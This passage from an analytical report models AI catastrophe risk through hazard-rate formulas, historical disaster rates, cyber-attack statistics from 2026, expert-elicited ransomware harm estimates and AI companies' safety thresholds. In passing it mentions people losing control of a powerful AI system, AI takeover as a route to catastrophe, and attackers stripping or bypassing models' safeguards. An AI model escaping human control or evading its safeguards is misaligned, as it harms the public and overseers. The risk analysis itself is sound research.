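The requirement that the combined harm exceed the sum of the separate harms is demanding. The delayed outbreak meets it because the cyberattack multiplies the damage from the disease. But harms can also overlap. An attacker gains little by disabling a power station that is already offline, so the two attacks do less damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales aims only to show that a catastrophic interaction is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately ignores AI's benefits for defence to study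 the worst cases. Bales therefore doesn't estimate the size of the interaction, but does give the cost of a single harm, the £92 million that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a mechanism by which harms could interact. On this accumulative path, many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which society can't recover. That last shock might be no worse than earlier ones that society survived. Most writing about extinction from AI is instead about a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

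Under this mechanism, resilience falls when damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, and each month one disruption removes 5 points and repairs restore 3. A shock that takes 40 points to survive becomes fatal after about 30 months. With two disruptions a month, the net loss rises from 2 points to 7, and the same shock becomes fatal in under nine months. If there is one disruption a month and repairs restore all 5 points, the shock remains survivable. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds outside the paper's scope, so the theory can't yet be used to estimate how close any real society is to one. Evidence on how long hospitals, electricity grids or election authorities take to recover from attacks would be a first step towards such an estimate.

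Policy organisations write about "convergence", a looser idea. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* page covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, but it mostly describes AI as a shared cause that worsens each of them separately, without interaction between the domains. The exception is the nuclear entry, which describes how AI could expose arsenals to cyberattack, drive escalation through disinformation, and weaken deterrence through better surveillance. The page doesn't estimate the probability or size of these specific links between domains, and it describes no link between biology and either hacking or persuasion.

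The Federation of American Scientists drew on workshops with over 300 participants for its own convergence report. The Future of Life Institute funded the report, so agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The report uses the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence, and its summary also describes how these factors can affect each other. For example, weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but if people lose control of the system as a result, the system itself becomes a threat. The formula can't represent this without another equation for how much threat a given vulnerability creates.

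Interacting harms are also hard to combine in a single forecast with capabilities that speed each other up in a runaway loop. Bales assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no single actor will dominate the world. Rapidly self-improving AI could make both assumptions false. Bales allows that they may hold for only a short period. If so, a polycrisis would have to cause its damage before that rapid improvement began.

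## From growing capability to a yearly chance of catastrophe

A growth curve contains no probabilities, however steep it is and whether or not the capabilities speed each other up. To get from capability to a chance of disaster, a forecaster needs a hazard model, a formula that turns conditions in a given year into the chance of catastrophe in that year. The simplest version has two factors:

hazard rate = number of actors with access × yearly chance that each causes a catastrophe

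An actor is any person, group or government that could use the dangerous technology. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the hazard rate is 1% a year. Capability can affect both the number of actors and each actor's chance, because a model that is cheap to run increases the number of actors and one that is better at biology may make each of them more likely to succeed.

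Like the factors in expected cyber losses, these factors multiply by definition, so their growth rates add. If the number of actors grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year and the danger per actor at 15%, the hazard rate grows at 35% and doubles every two years. The number of actors alone would take about three and a half years to double. If catastrophe can arrive by several independent routes, such as an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover, the total hazard rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

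### From a hazard rate to a cumulative probability

To survive until a given date, a civilisation has to survive every year before it. The chance that it fails to do so depends on the hazard added up over the whole period:

cumulative probability = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard

If the hazard rate starts at h and grows at a continuous rate g, then after T years:

H = h × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

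The result is a Gompertz curve, named after Benjamin Gompertz, an actuary who noticed in 1825 that adults' death rates rise exponentially with age. The curve stays near zero for a long time and then climbs almost to 100% within a few doublings of the hazard rate. For the probability to rise from 10% to 95%, H must grow from 0.105 to 3.0, a 28-fold increase, or 4.8 doublings. The starting hazard affects when this climb begins but has almost no effect on how long it lasts. If the hazard rate doubles every two years, the climb takes about ten years, and if it doubles every 35 years, the climb takes nearly 170.

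### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin (2018) use a model of this kind in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* to argue that the risk will go from negligible to near certain within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s. They reason that as technology gets cheaper, more actors can afford it, and the technology also becomes more dangerous. Their main examples are synthetic biology and AI. They were responding to an earlier model by Sotos, in which the number of actors and the danger from each stay constant and a civilisation typically lasts hundreds or thousands of years.

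Their first calculation lets only the number of actors grow. It starts with one actor, who has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe, and uses this formula:

cumulative probability = 1 − 0.99999^(t × e^(0.5t))

The formula has two mistakes. The exponent should be the number of actor-years so far, where one actor with access for one year counts as one. But the formula multiplies the current number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as if they had all had access from the start. After 20 years there are about 22,000 actors, so the formula gives 440,000 actor-years. The true total is about 44,000, because most of those actors arrived recently. The second mistake is in the growth rate. Shovelain and Turchin say that the number of actors doubles every two years, but at a rate of 0.5 it doubles every 1.4 years.

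| Version | Reaches 10% | Reaches 95% | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the draft | 13.3 years | 19.3 years | 6.0 years |
| Actor-years added up correctly | 17.1 years | 23.8 years | 6.7 years |
| Also doubling every two years | 23.7 years | 33.3 years | 9.7 years |

The corrections delay near-certainty by 14 years, but the probability still takes about a decade to climb from 10% to 95%. So if the hazard rate does double every two years, the mathematics supports the idea of a dangerous decade, but not the draft's dates for it. The draft's table labels year 10 of the model as 2020, "for illustration only", and has the probability rise from 1.4% that year to 98.7% in 2030. With both corrections, it would rise from 0.1% to 2.9% over the same decade, and the climb from 10% to 95% would run from about 2034 to 2043.

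Shovelain and Turchin also give no evidence for their inputs, which are a single actor at the start and a chance of 1 in 100,000. They say the model is not very sensitive to such choices, because a tenfold change in the chance moves their curve by only five years (6.6 years after the corrections). But nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten, and a thousandfold error would move the dates by 20 years.

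Another argument in the draft could support the higher growth rate. On Shovelain and Turchin's figures for the United States, wealth is so unevenly spread that halving a product's price triples the number of people who can afford it. If prices halved every two years, the number of actors would grow at 0.55 a year, even faster than in their formula. This assumes that price is what keeps people from using a technology, which is doubtful when the technology also takes skill.

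In a second calculation, each actor's yearly chance of causing the catastrophe grows too, and the catastrophe becomes almost certain within three years. But the model breaks down because the chance per actor passes 100% shortly before the end of year three, which is impossible for a probability. The draft contains a question about how to prevent this.

The draft has several other notes like this. One is a question about why an alternative formula multiplies together the survival chances for each year, when substituting the current number of actors would be simpler. The alternative formula is correct and avoids the first mistake. Shovelain and Turchin stopped working on the draft in 2018 and later published it unfinished, so errors are not surprising. The author who posted it still thinks that accumulated risk grows "hyper-exponentially", but now expects the main dangers to be AI and warfare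 with billions of drones.

### Who the actors are

The number of actors can't double forever. In the corrected model, it reaches about 100,000 by the time the cumulative probability reaches 95%. That is a small share of humanity, but perhaps more people than could ever do the dangerous task. If growth stopped at 10,000 actors, the probability would take 54 years to reach 95% instead of 33. If growth stopped at 1,000, it would take more than 300 years. A low limit therefore helps a lot, but the cumulative probability keeps rising because a limit only stops the hazard rate from growing.

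AI might remove this limit, because AI systems that act on their own can be copied easily. But a million copies of one AI system would not be independent actors, and they would probably behave alike. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore much lower than the risk model implies if they are all safe, and much higher if they share a dangerous flaw.

The model also assumes that the thousandth actor is as dangerous as the first. Later actors may be less careful than the specialist laboratories that had access before them. But they may also have less skill and money, and the people most determined to do harm may not wait for prices to fall. If the number of actors keeps doubling, and each new group is half as dangerous per person as the group before, then each doubling adds half the original hazard rate. The hazard rate therefore grows linearly while the number of actors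 grows exponentially. After ten doublings, there are 1,024 times as many actors, but the hazard rate is only six times as high.

Very few people want to kill on a mass scale. Shovelain and Turchin's model leaves out motives and gives every actor the same small chance of using the technology dangerously, but a handful of actors may account for nearly all the danger. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes that about three-quarters were linked to states. The number of hostile states does not double every two years. The RUSI evidence concerns disruption and spying rather than mass killing, but it suggests that counting everyone with access would be a poor way to measure serious threats.

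One good reply is that even very rare intentions matter if enough people have access. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a certain tool, the expected number of such people with access is 0.01 when 10,000 people have it and 10 when 10 million do. Another good reply is that a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting one. Shovelain and Turchin think the most dangerous actors are those who take a calculated risk and underestimate it. Their example is the scientists who tested the first nuclear bomb after considering whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

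### The historical record

If technology were steadily raising the hazard rate, catastrophes might have become more frequent over time. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for such a trend in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate was 0.2% a year.

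Steinhardt also counted events that killed at least 0.1% of the population, and found no trend between 1500 and 1900. Two statistical tests could not distinguish the counts from a constant rate. He counted many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950, but suspects this is mostly because records improved. He counted one famine and one major war in the second half of the 20th century, compared with nine famines and five major wars in the first.

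This is strong evidence against rapid growth in the past. Even 1% growth a year would have made catastrophes 55 times as common by 1900 as in 1500, which would be hard to miss. But technology advanced slowly for most of that period. Steinhardt considers whether it would be better to measure risk per doubling of world output than per year. Output doubled as many times between 1900 and today as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If each doubling carried the same risk, there should be many more catastrophes per decade now. He doesn't see this in the data, though he says that this needs more analysis.

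The record is much weaker evidence against a danger that has only just begun to grow. In the corrected version of Shovelain and Turchin's model, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 20 years is only 2.9%, so 20 years without one is the expected result. Steinhardt expects AI to raise the base rate. From counts of past events, he puts the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity at about 5% over 25 years. He then adds another 10% for AI, a personal judgement based on the features it shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to copy itself. Together these amount to a hazard rate of about 0.65% a year, roughly three times the historical rate.

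Smaller disasters could provide an earlier warning. In Steinhardt's data, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity within a decade were about 40 times as common as those that killed at least 10%. If the sizes of AI disasters are distributed similarly, a rising hazard rate should first appear as more frequent small disasters. Shovelain and Turchin add that a medium-sized disaster could halt technological progress before anyone could cause a larger one.

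### How quickly access spreads

Most of the best AI models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer, who can watch for misuse and ban people. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and no one can take it back. The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one is therefore a rough measure of how long an ability stays under control.

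AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this delay at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. AISI also did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

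AISI estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put open models at between about a third and just over half of the frontier's time horizon. Open models are also cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

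A shorter lag makes dangerous abilities widely available sooner, but it doesn't make them grow faster. If the typical lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 and stayed there, the number of people with access to any given ability would follow the same curve two and a half months earlier. The growth rate would rise only if the lag kept shrinking, which it may not. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, a newer open model released in July, performed significantly below the latest closed models. AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, and in biology people with access to a model may still lack access to a laboratory.

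### Adding defences

So far the model has treated defences as fixed. The obvious way to include them is with a third factor:

hazard rate = number of actors × danger per actor × share of attempts that defences fail to stop

The third factor, the share of attempts that get through, can shrink exponentially, just as the other two can grow. If the number of actors and the danger per actor each grow at 20% a year, and this share falls at 10%, the hazard rate grows at a net rate of 30%. Defenders can lower the hazard rate without stopping every attempt, as long as the share that gets through falls faster than the other two factors together grow.

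The next table starts with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and changes only the net growth rate, which is continuous.

| Net growth rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% a year | 6.2% | 74% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| +10% a year | 1.7% | 6.2% | 77% | 100% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 100% |
| −10% a year | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The cumulative probability reaches 50% in about 18 years at 30% net growth, but never exceeds 1% at a 10% net decline. After ten years, a catastrophe is still unlikely in every row, so nobody could tell from a decade without one which row describes the world. The long-run probability depends almost entirely on the difference between two growth rates, and forecasters don't have good data on either.

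### Attackers and defenders who both get better

AI tools that find software flaws can help both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to fix them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, more investment on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

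In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders haven't fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
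| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders are both weak at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools help the attackers. Once both are good at it, defenders find nearly every flaw that attackers do, but this helps only if they then fix those flaws. If defenders fix only half of what they find, they never gain the advantage.

Repairs are currently falling behind discovery. Aspen Digital, reviewing the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, concludes that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that finding and patching every flaw by hand cannot keep pace with discovery by machines. Defenders can avoid this problem by writing software that rules out whole classes of flaw, but replacing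 old systems takes years.

Security specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue has a point about defences that a supplier can update everywhere at once, but Papadatos's point applies to the many organisations that still run old equipment, which attackers can choose to target.

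Britain is building up its cyber defences. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations about suspected attacks, rose by 52% in a year. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, a scheme for basic protections, rose by almost 20%. At those rates, enrolment would double in 20 months and certifications in nearly four years, both much slower than the growth in AI cyber capability. But neither figure measures the share of attacks that get through, which the hazard model requires. A single automated defence could protect thousands of organisations, while a certificate may do little against a capable state.

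### Growth and spending on safety

Defences also depend on how much people are willing to pay for them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this willingness rises as societies get richer, and that it can make the hazard rate rise at first and then fall. Their hazard rate is for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, and has this form:

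hazard rate = constant × (technology)^α × (share of potential output consumed)^β

Whatever society doesn't consume goes to safety, either directly or by giving up risky ways of producing things. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and a society spends the entire gain on safety, its consumption stays the same but the share consumed halves, so the hazard rate falls by half overall.

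Whether it will do so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people soon have most of what they want, another luxury matters less to them than a better chance of staying alive to enjoy what they already have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if this effect is strong enough, the best policy makes the hazard rate fall so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely, and that if it is weaker, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

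They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, following an older estimate by the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, the rate grows at 2% a year until around 2049, then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. With their settings, the rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so most of the danger comes after the peak.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster technological growth usually makes long-term survival more likely. If each level of technology carries a certain hazard rate, faster growth means less time spent at the dangerous levels. In the simulation, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that this may not apply if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than from having them, because speeding up does not reduce the number of risky inventions.

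The contrast with Shovelain and Turchin comes mostly from the growth rates. A hazard rate that grows at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, which gives governments decades to respond, but they have much less time if it doubles every two years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a single planner who chooses the best policy and can change it immediately. In one of their own examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances, and speeding up technology can then turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Fast AI progress under slow-moving governments looks more like that example than like a world run by such a planner.

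### Attacks in 2026

No one can observe the yearly chance of catastrophe directly, but governments count cyberattacks. If harm increases smoothly as capability grows, these counts should have risen too. AISI's estimated doubling time implies that cyber capability grew about sixfold in a year.

British figures for the year to August 2026 don't show anything like this. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's totals as 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the previous year's totals as 1,727 reports, with 429 needing support and 204 nationally significant. Reports therefore rose by 6% while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. A change in how the NCSC classifies incidents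 could explain some of the fall. Nationally significant incidents had also more than doubled the year before, from 89 to 204, so a single year's change is a poor guide to the trend.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gives no count. For Japan, Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives monthly figures for data breaches that businesses reported to the country's privacy regulator. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

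| Period in 2026 | Reported breaches | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and October. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so 830 reports may stem from far fewer attacks.

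The increase between the last two rows is more likely a sudden step than exponential growth. Attackers adopted a new kind of tool within a few weeks, and growth should slow once most of them have it or the easiest targets are gone. If the growth were exponential, the two rows would imply a doubling time of about ten days and more than 50,000 reports a day by mid-January. The NCSC blames ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software, which runs teams of AI agents, began as a legitimate way for companies to test their own security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has found it running on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

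In the hazard model, this looks like growth in the number of actors rather than in what each can do. The NCSC says that the weaknesses under attack are not new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Capability had been rising for years, but the surge came only once the tools were cheap and easy to use. An ability can therefore exist for a long time before its misuse suddenly becomes widespread, and a capability curve alone would not have predicted when this surge would come.

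We can infer less from the surge about the chance of catastrophe. Of the October breaches in Japan, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, while 22 affected a million or more. These are serious losses of privacy, but far from mass deaths. The new tools are mainly used against easy targets, such as systems with default or leaked passwords, so they probably increase small attacks much more than catastrophic ones. Five times as many attacks would mean five times the hazard only if the share that became disasters stayed the same. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warns of a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale.

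## Risk models that use data and expert estimates

The hazard models above ran mostly on assumed inputs. To replace assumptions with estimates, some analysts borrow from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers put probabilities on accidents that have rarely or never happened. The most detailed attempt for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

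1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate every factor for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Pick an indicator of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark.
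5. Ask experts how the factor would change at different levels of performance on that benchmark.
6. Run a simulation that combines the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the yearly harm.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### One scenario, from benchmark score to dollars

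The fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. A criminal group of about ten professionals breaks into a company's network, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. From industry surveys, police reports and security firms' data, the team estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

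10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% is also a product, in this case of the chances that each stage of the attack succeeds if the earlier stages did. For example, the team put the chance of spreading from the first machine to the rest of the network at 65%. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because about 70% of victims don't pay.

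The team checked the baseline in two ways. First, they calculated that if everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these groups do in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This calculation depends on the team's own guess at how many people work in ransomware. Second, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one security expert for review, and the expert objected to all three.

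To add AI to the model, the team used tasks from two benchmarks. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. Nine security experts then considered what the value of a given factor would be if a particular task were the hardest that an AI could reliably do and attackers had full access to that AI. "Reliably" meant more than nine times out of ten. BountyBench tasks informed the estimates for breaking in and for the number of attackers, and Cybench tasks informed those for encryption and recovery costs.

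For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone. To save effort, the team didn't ask about any stage that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

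Anyone can now look up a model's benchmark scores, find the hardest task they correspond to, and use the experts' estimates for that task. In October 2025 the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The simulation draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values to estimate yearly harm, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run uses one expert's estimates for every factor, so a pessimist's estimates stay together.

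Murray and colleagues publish detailed results for this scenario from a second panel, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five fictional security experts. The table gives the most likely value of each quantity, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Quantity | Best models of October 2025 | A model that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
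| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Harm per year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The $103 million in the table and the $102 million baseline are different kinds of estimate, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies single best guesses, while the figure in the table is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average can be much higher. Comparing the table's two columns is safer, and the most likely harm roughly doubles between them. But the range within the first column spans a factor of about 200, so the uncertainty at one level of capability is much larger than the difference between the levels.

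### Results from the nine cyber models

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for a model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

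The biggest increase at the October 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that AI was already good at writing personalised emails and gathering information about their recipients. This is the scenario in which hacking and persuasion are most closely connected, but neither benchmark tests social engineering. The team therefore had to assume that scores on hacking tasks are some guide to the ability to deceive people.

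Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That may be true, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact, as Murray and colleagues recognise. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate the average like this:

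average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for some quantity has a best guess of 100 and a range from 50 to 1,000, which gives an average of 242. If a simulated expert gives the same best guess for attackers with AI, but a range from 50 to 150, the average drops to 100. Expected harm would fall by more than half even though the best guess hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the same effect may have hidden some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

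Only the small-firm ransomware scenario had a panel of human experts, so simulated and human estimates can be compared only there. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times larger. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But the human panel had problems too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

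The models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get around all of an AI system's safeguards. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably try if attacks succeeded more often. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

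I think the strongest case for the exercise is that it can turn out to be wrong.

Numerical forecasts are easier to test than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, which fits almost any outcome. For example, a forecast of ten times as much damage would be wrong if the damage then stayed level. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can do every BountyBench task, each ransomware group will make so many more attacks that security companies should notice the increase.

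The benchmarks limit how long such a model stays useful. By July 2026 the best AI systems were solving about 93% of Cybench, so the factors tied to it were near the top of the experts' scale. Further progress in hacking would not change those estimates until the team chose a harder benchmark and collected new estimates from the experts, which can take them up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

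### From expected harm to a threshold

Expected harm could also give companies and regulators a common measure of danger. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the SaferAI approach to look for minimum thresholds that every AI company could share. They estimate the yearly harm from each route of attack in the same way, then compare the totals with and without AI:

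additional harm = exposure × (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Exposure depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and potentially above 1 if anyone can download it.

The cyber analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides that cost among ten routes. By this calculation, public access to an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. The reference point is $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB-53, a law on catastrophic AI risk. To keep the added cost below that, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

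Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative but consider the conclusion about public access robust. Even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, the additional harm would be about $13.6 billion. However, the conclusion is robust mainly because the reference point of $1 billion is so low. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a model that increased it by just 0.3% would exceed that amount. The figure in the law also applies to a single incident, as they acknowledge, while theirs is an annual worldwide total.

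The cyber threshold they propose doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. A model would reach the lowest of several levels if it could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, at least some of the time on a budget of 100 million tokens. They require the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to rule out a single lucky run, but with the interval they chose, one success is enough. GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the higher levels, which concern finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems without help, now matter more.

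Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a quantitative threshold for biology. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to check their estimates against events, whereas there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks. Experts can still estimate the number of attempts, the chance of completing one and the number of casualties, but there is no record of past attacks to check those estimates against.

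The available tests don't fill this gap. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, some limited mainly by information and others by materials or practical skill. The measured gains from AI are largest in the stages limited mainly by information. If every stage must succeed, these gains may barely change the overall chance of a successful attack while a practical stage remains very difficult. They could matter more if attackers have several ways through that stage, or if laboratory automation makes it easier.

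A suitable indicator would cover all the stages, leave room for scores to rise, and have support from independent researchers. None of the indicators examined met all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a preset warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the later Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and the published factors have no confidence intervals, so the results can't show a trend in either direction.

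### Thresholds at the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes capabilities serious enough to require extra safeguards. The table summarises the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote from the versions available in mid-2026.

| Company | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper: help for expert-backed teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19 |
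| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or does the whole process itself |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

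The companies agree most closely on the lower level for biology. Even there, Anthropic has said that its wording makes it hard to be confident whether a model has reached that level, and that it will probably revise the wording. The companies differ most on cyber. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones but triggered no requirement under Anthropic's framework, because Anthropic had dropped cyber as a category in February 2026. Anthropic continued to test for hacking ability but had no written commitment to act on the results.

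This comparison covers cyber, biology and automated AI research, but not persuasion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does list harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover manipulation too, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber.

None of the thresholds in the table refers to a model's ability in another domain. As written, a model just below the thresholds for both biology and cyber would cross neither, however useful the combination might be to an attacker. A company might still catch such a model in a broader assessment. Murray and colleagues argue for modelling whole scenarios partly because a capability that causes little concern alone may become dangerous alongside another.

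A joint rule can limit the total expected harm from several capabilities. If a model's help with hacking and its help with fraud were each expected to cause $700 million of separate damage, the model would stay within a $1 billion limit on each but exceed a $1 billion limit on the total, which would be $1.4 billion. This works for harms that add up, but an attack that needs two capabilities at once requires its own scenario, with both capabilities among its factors.

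### A survey of 272 experts

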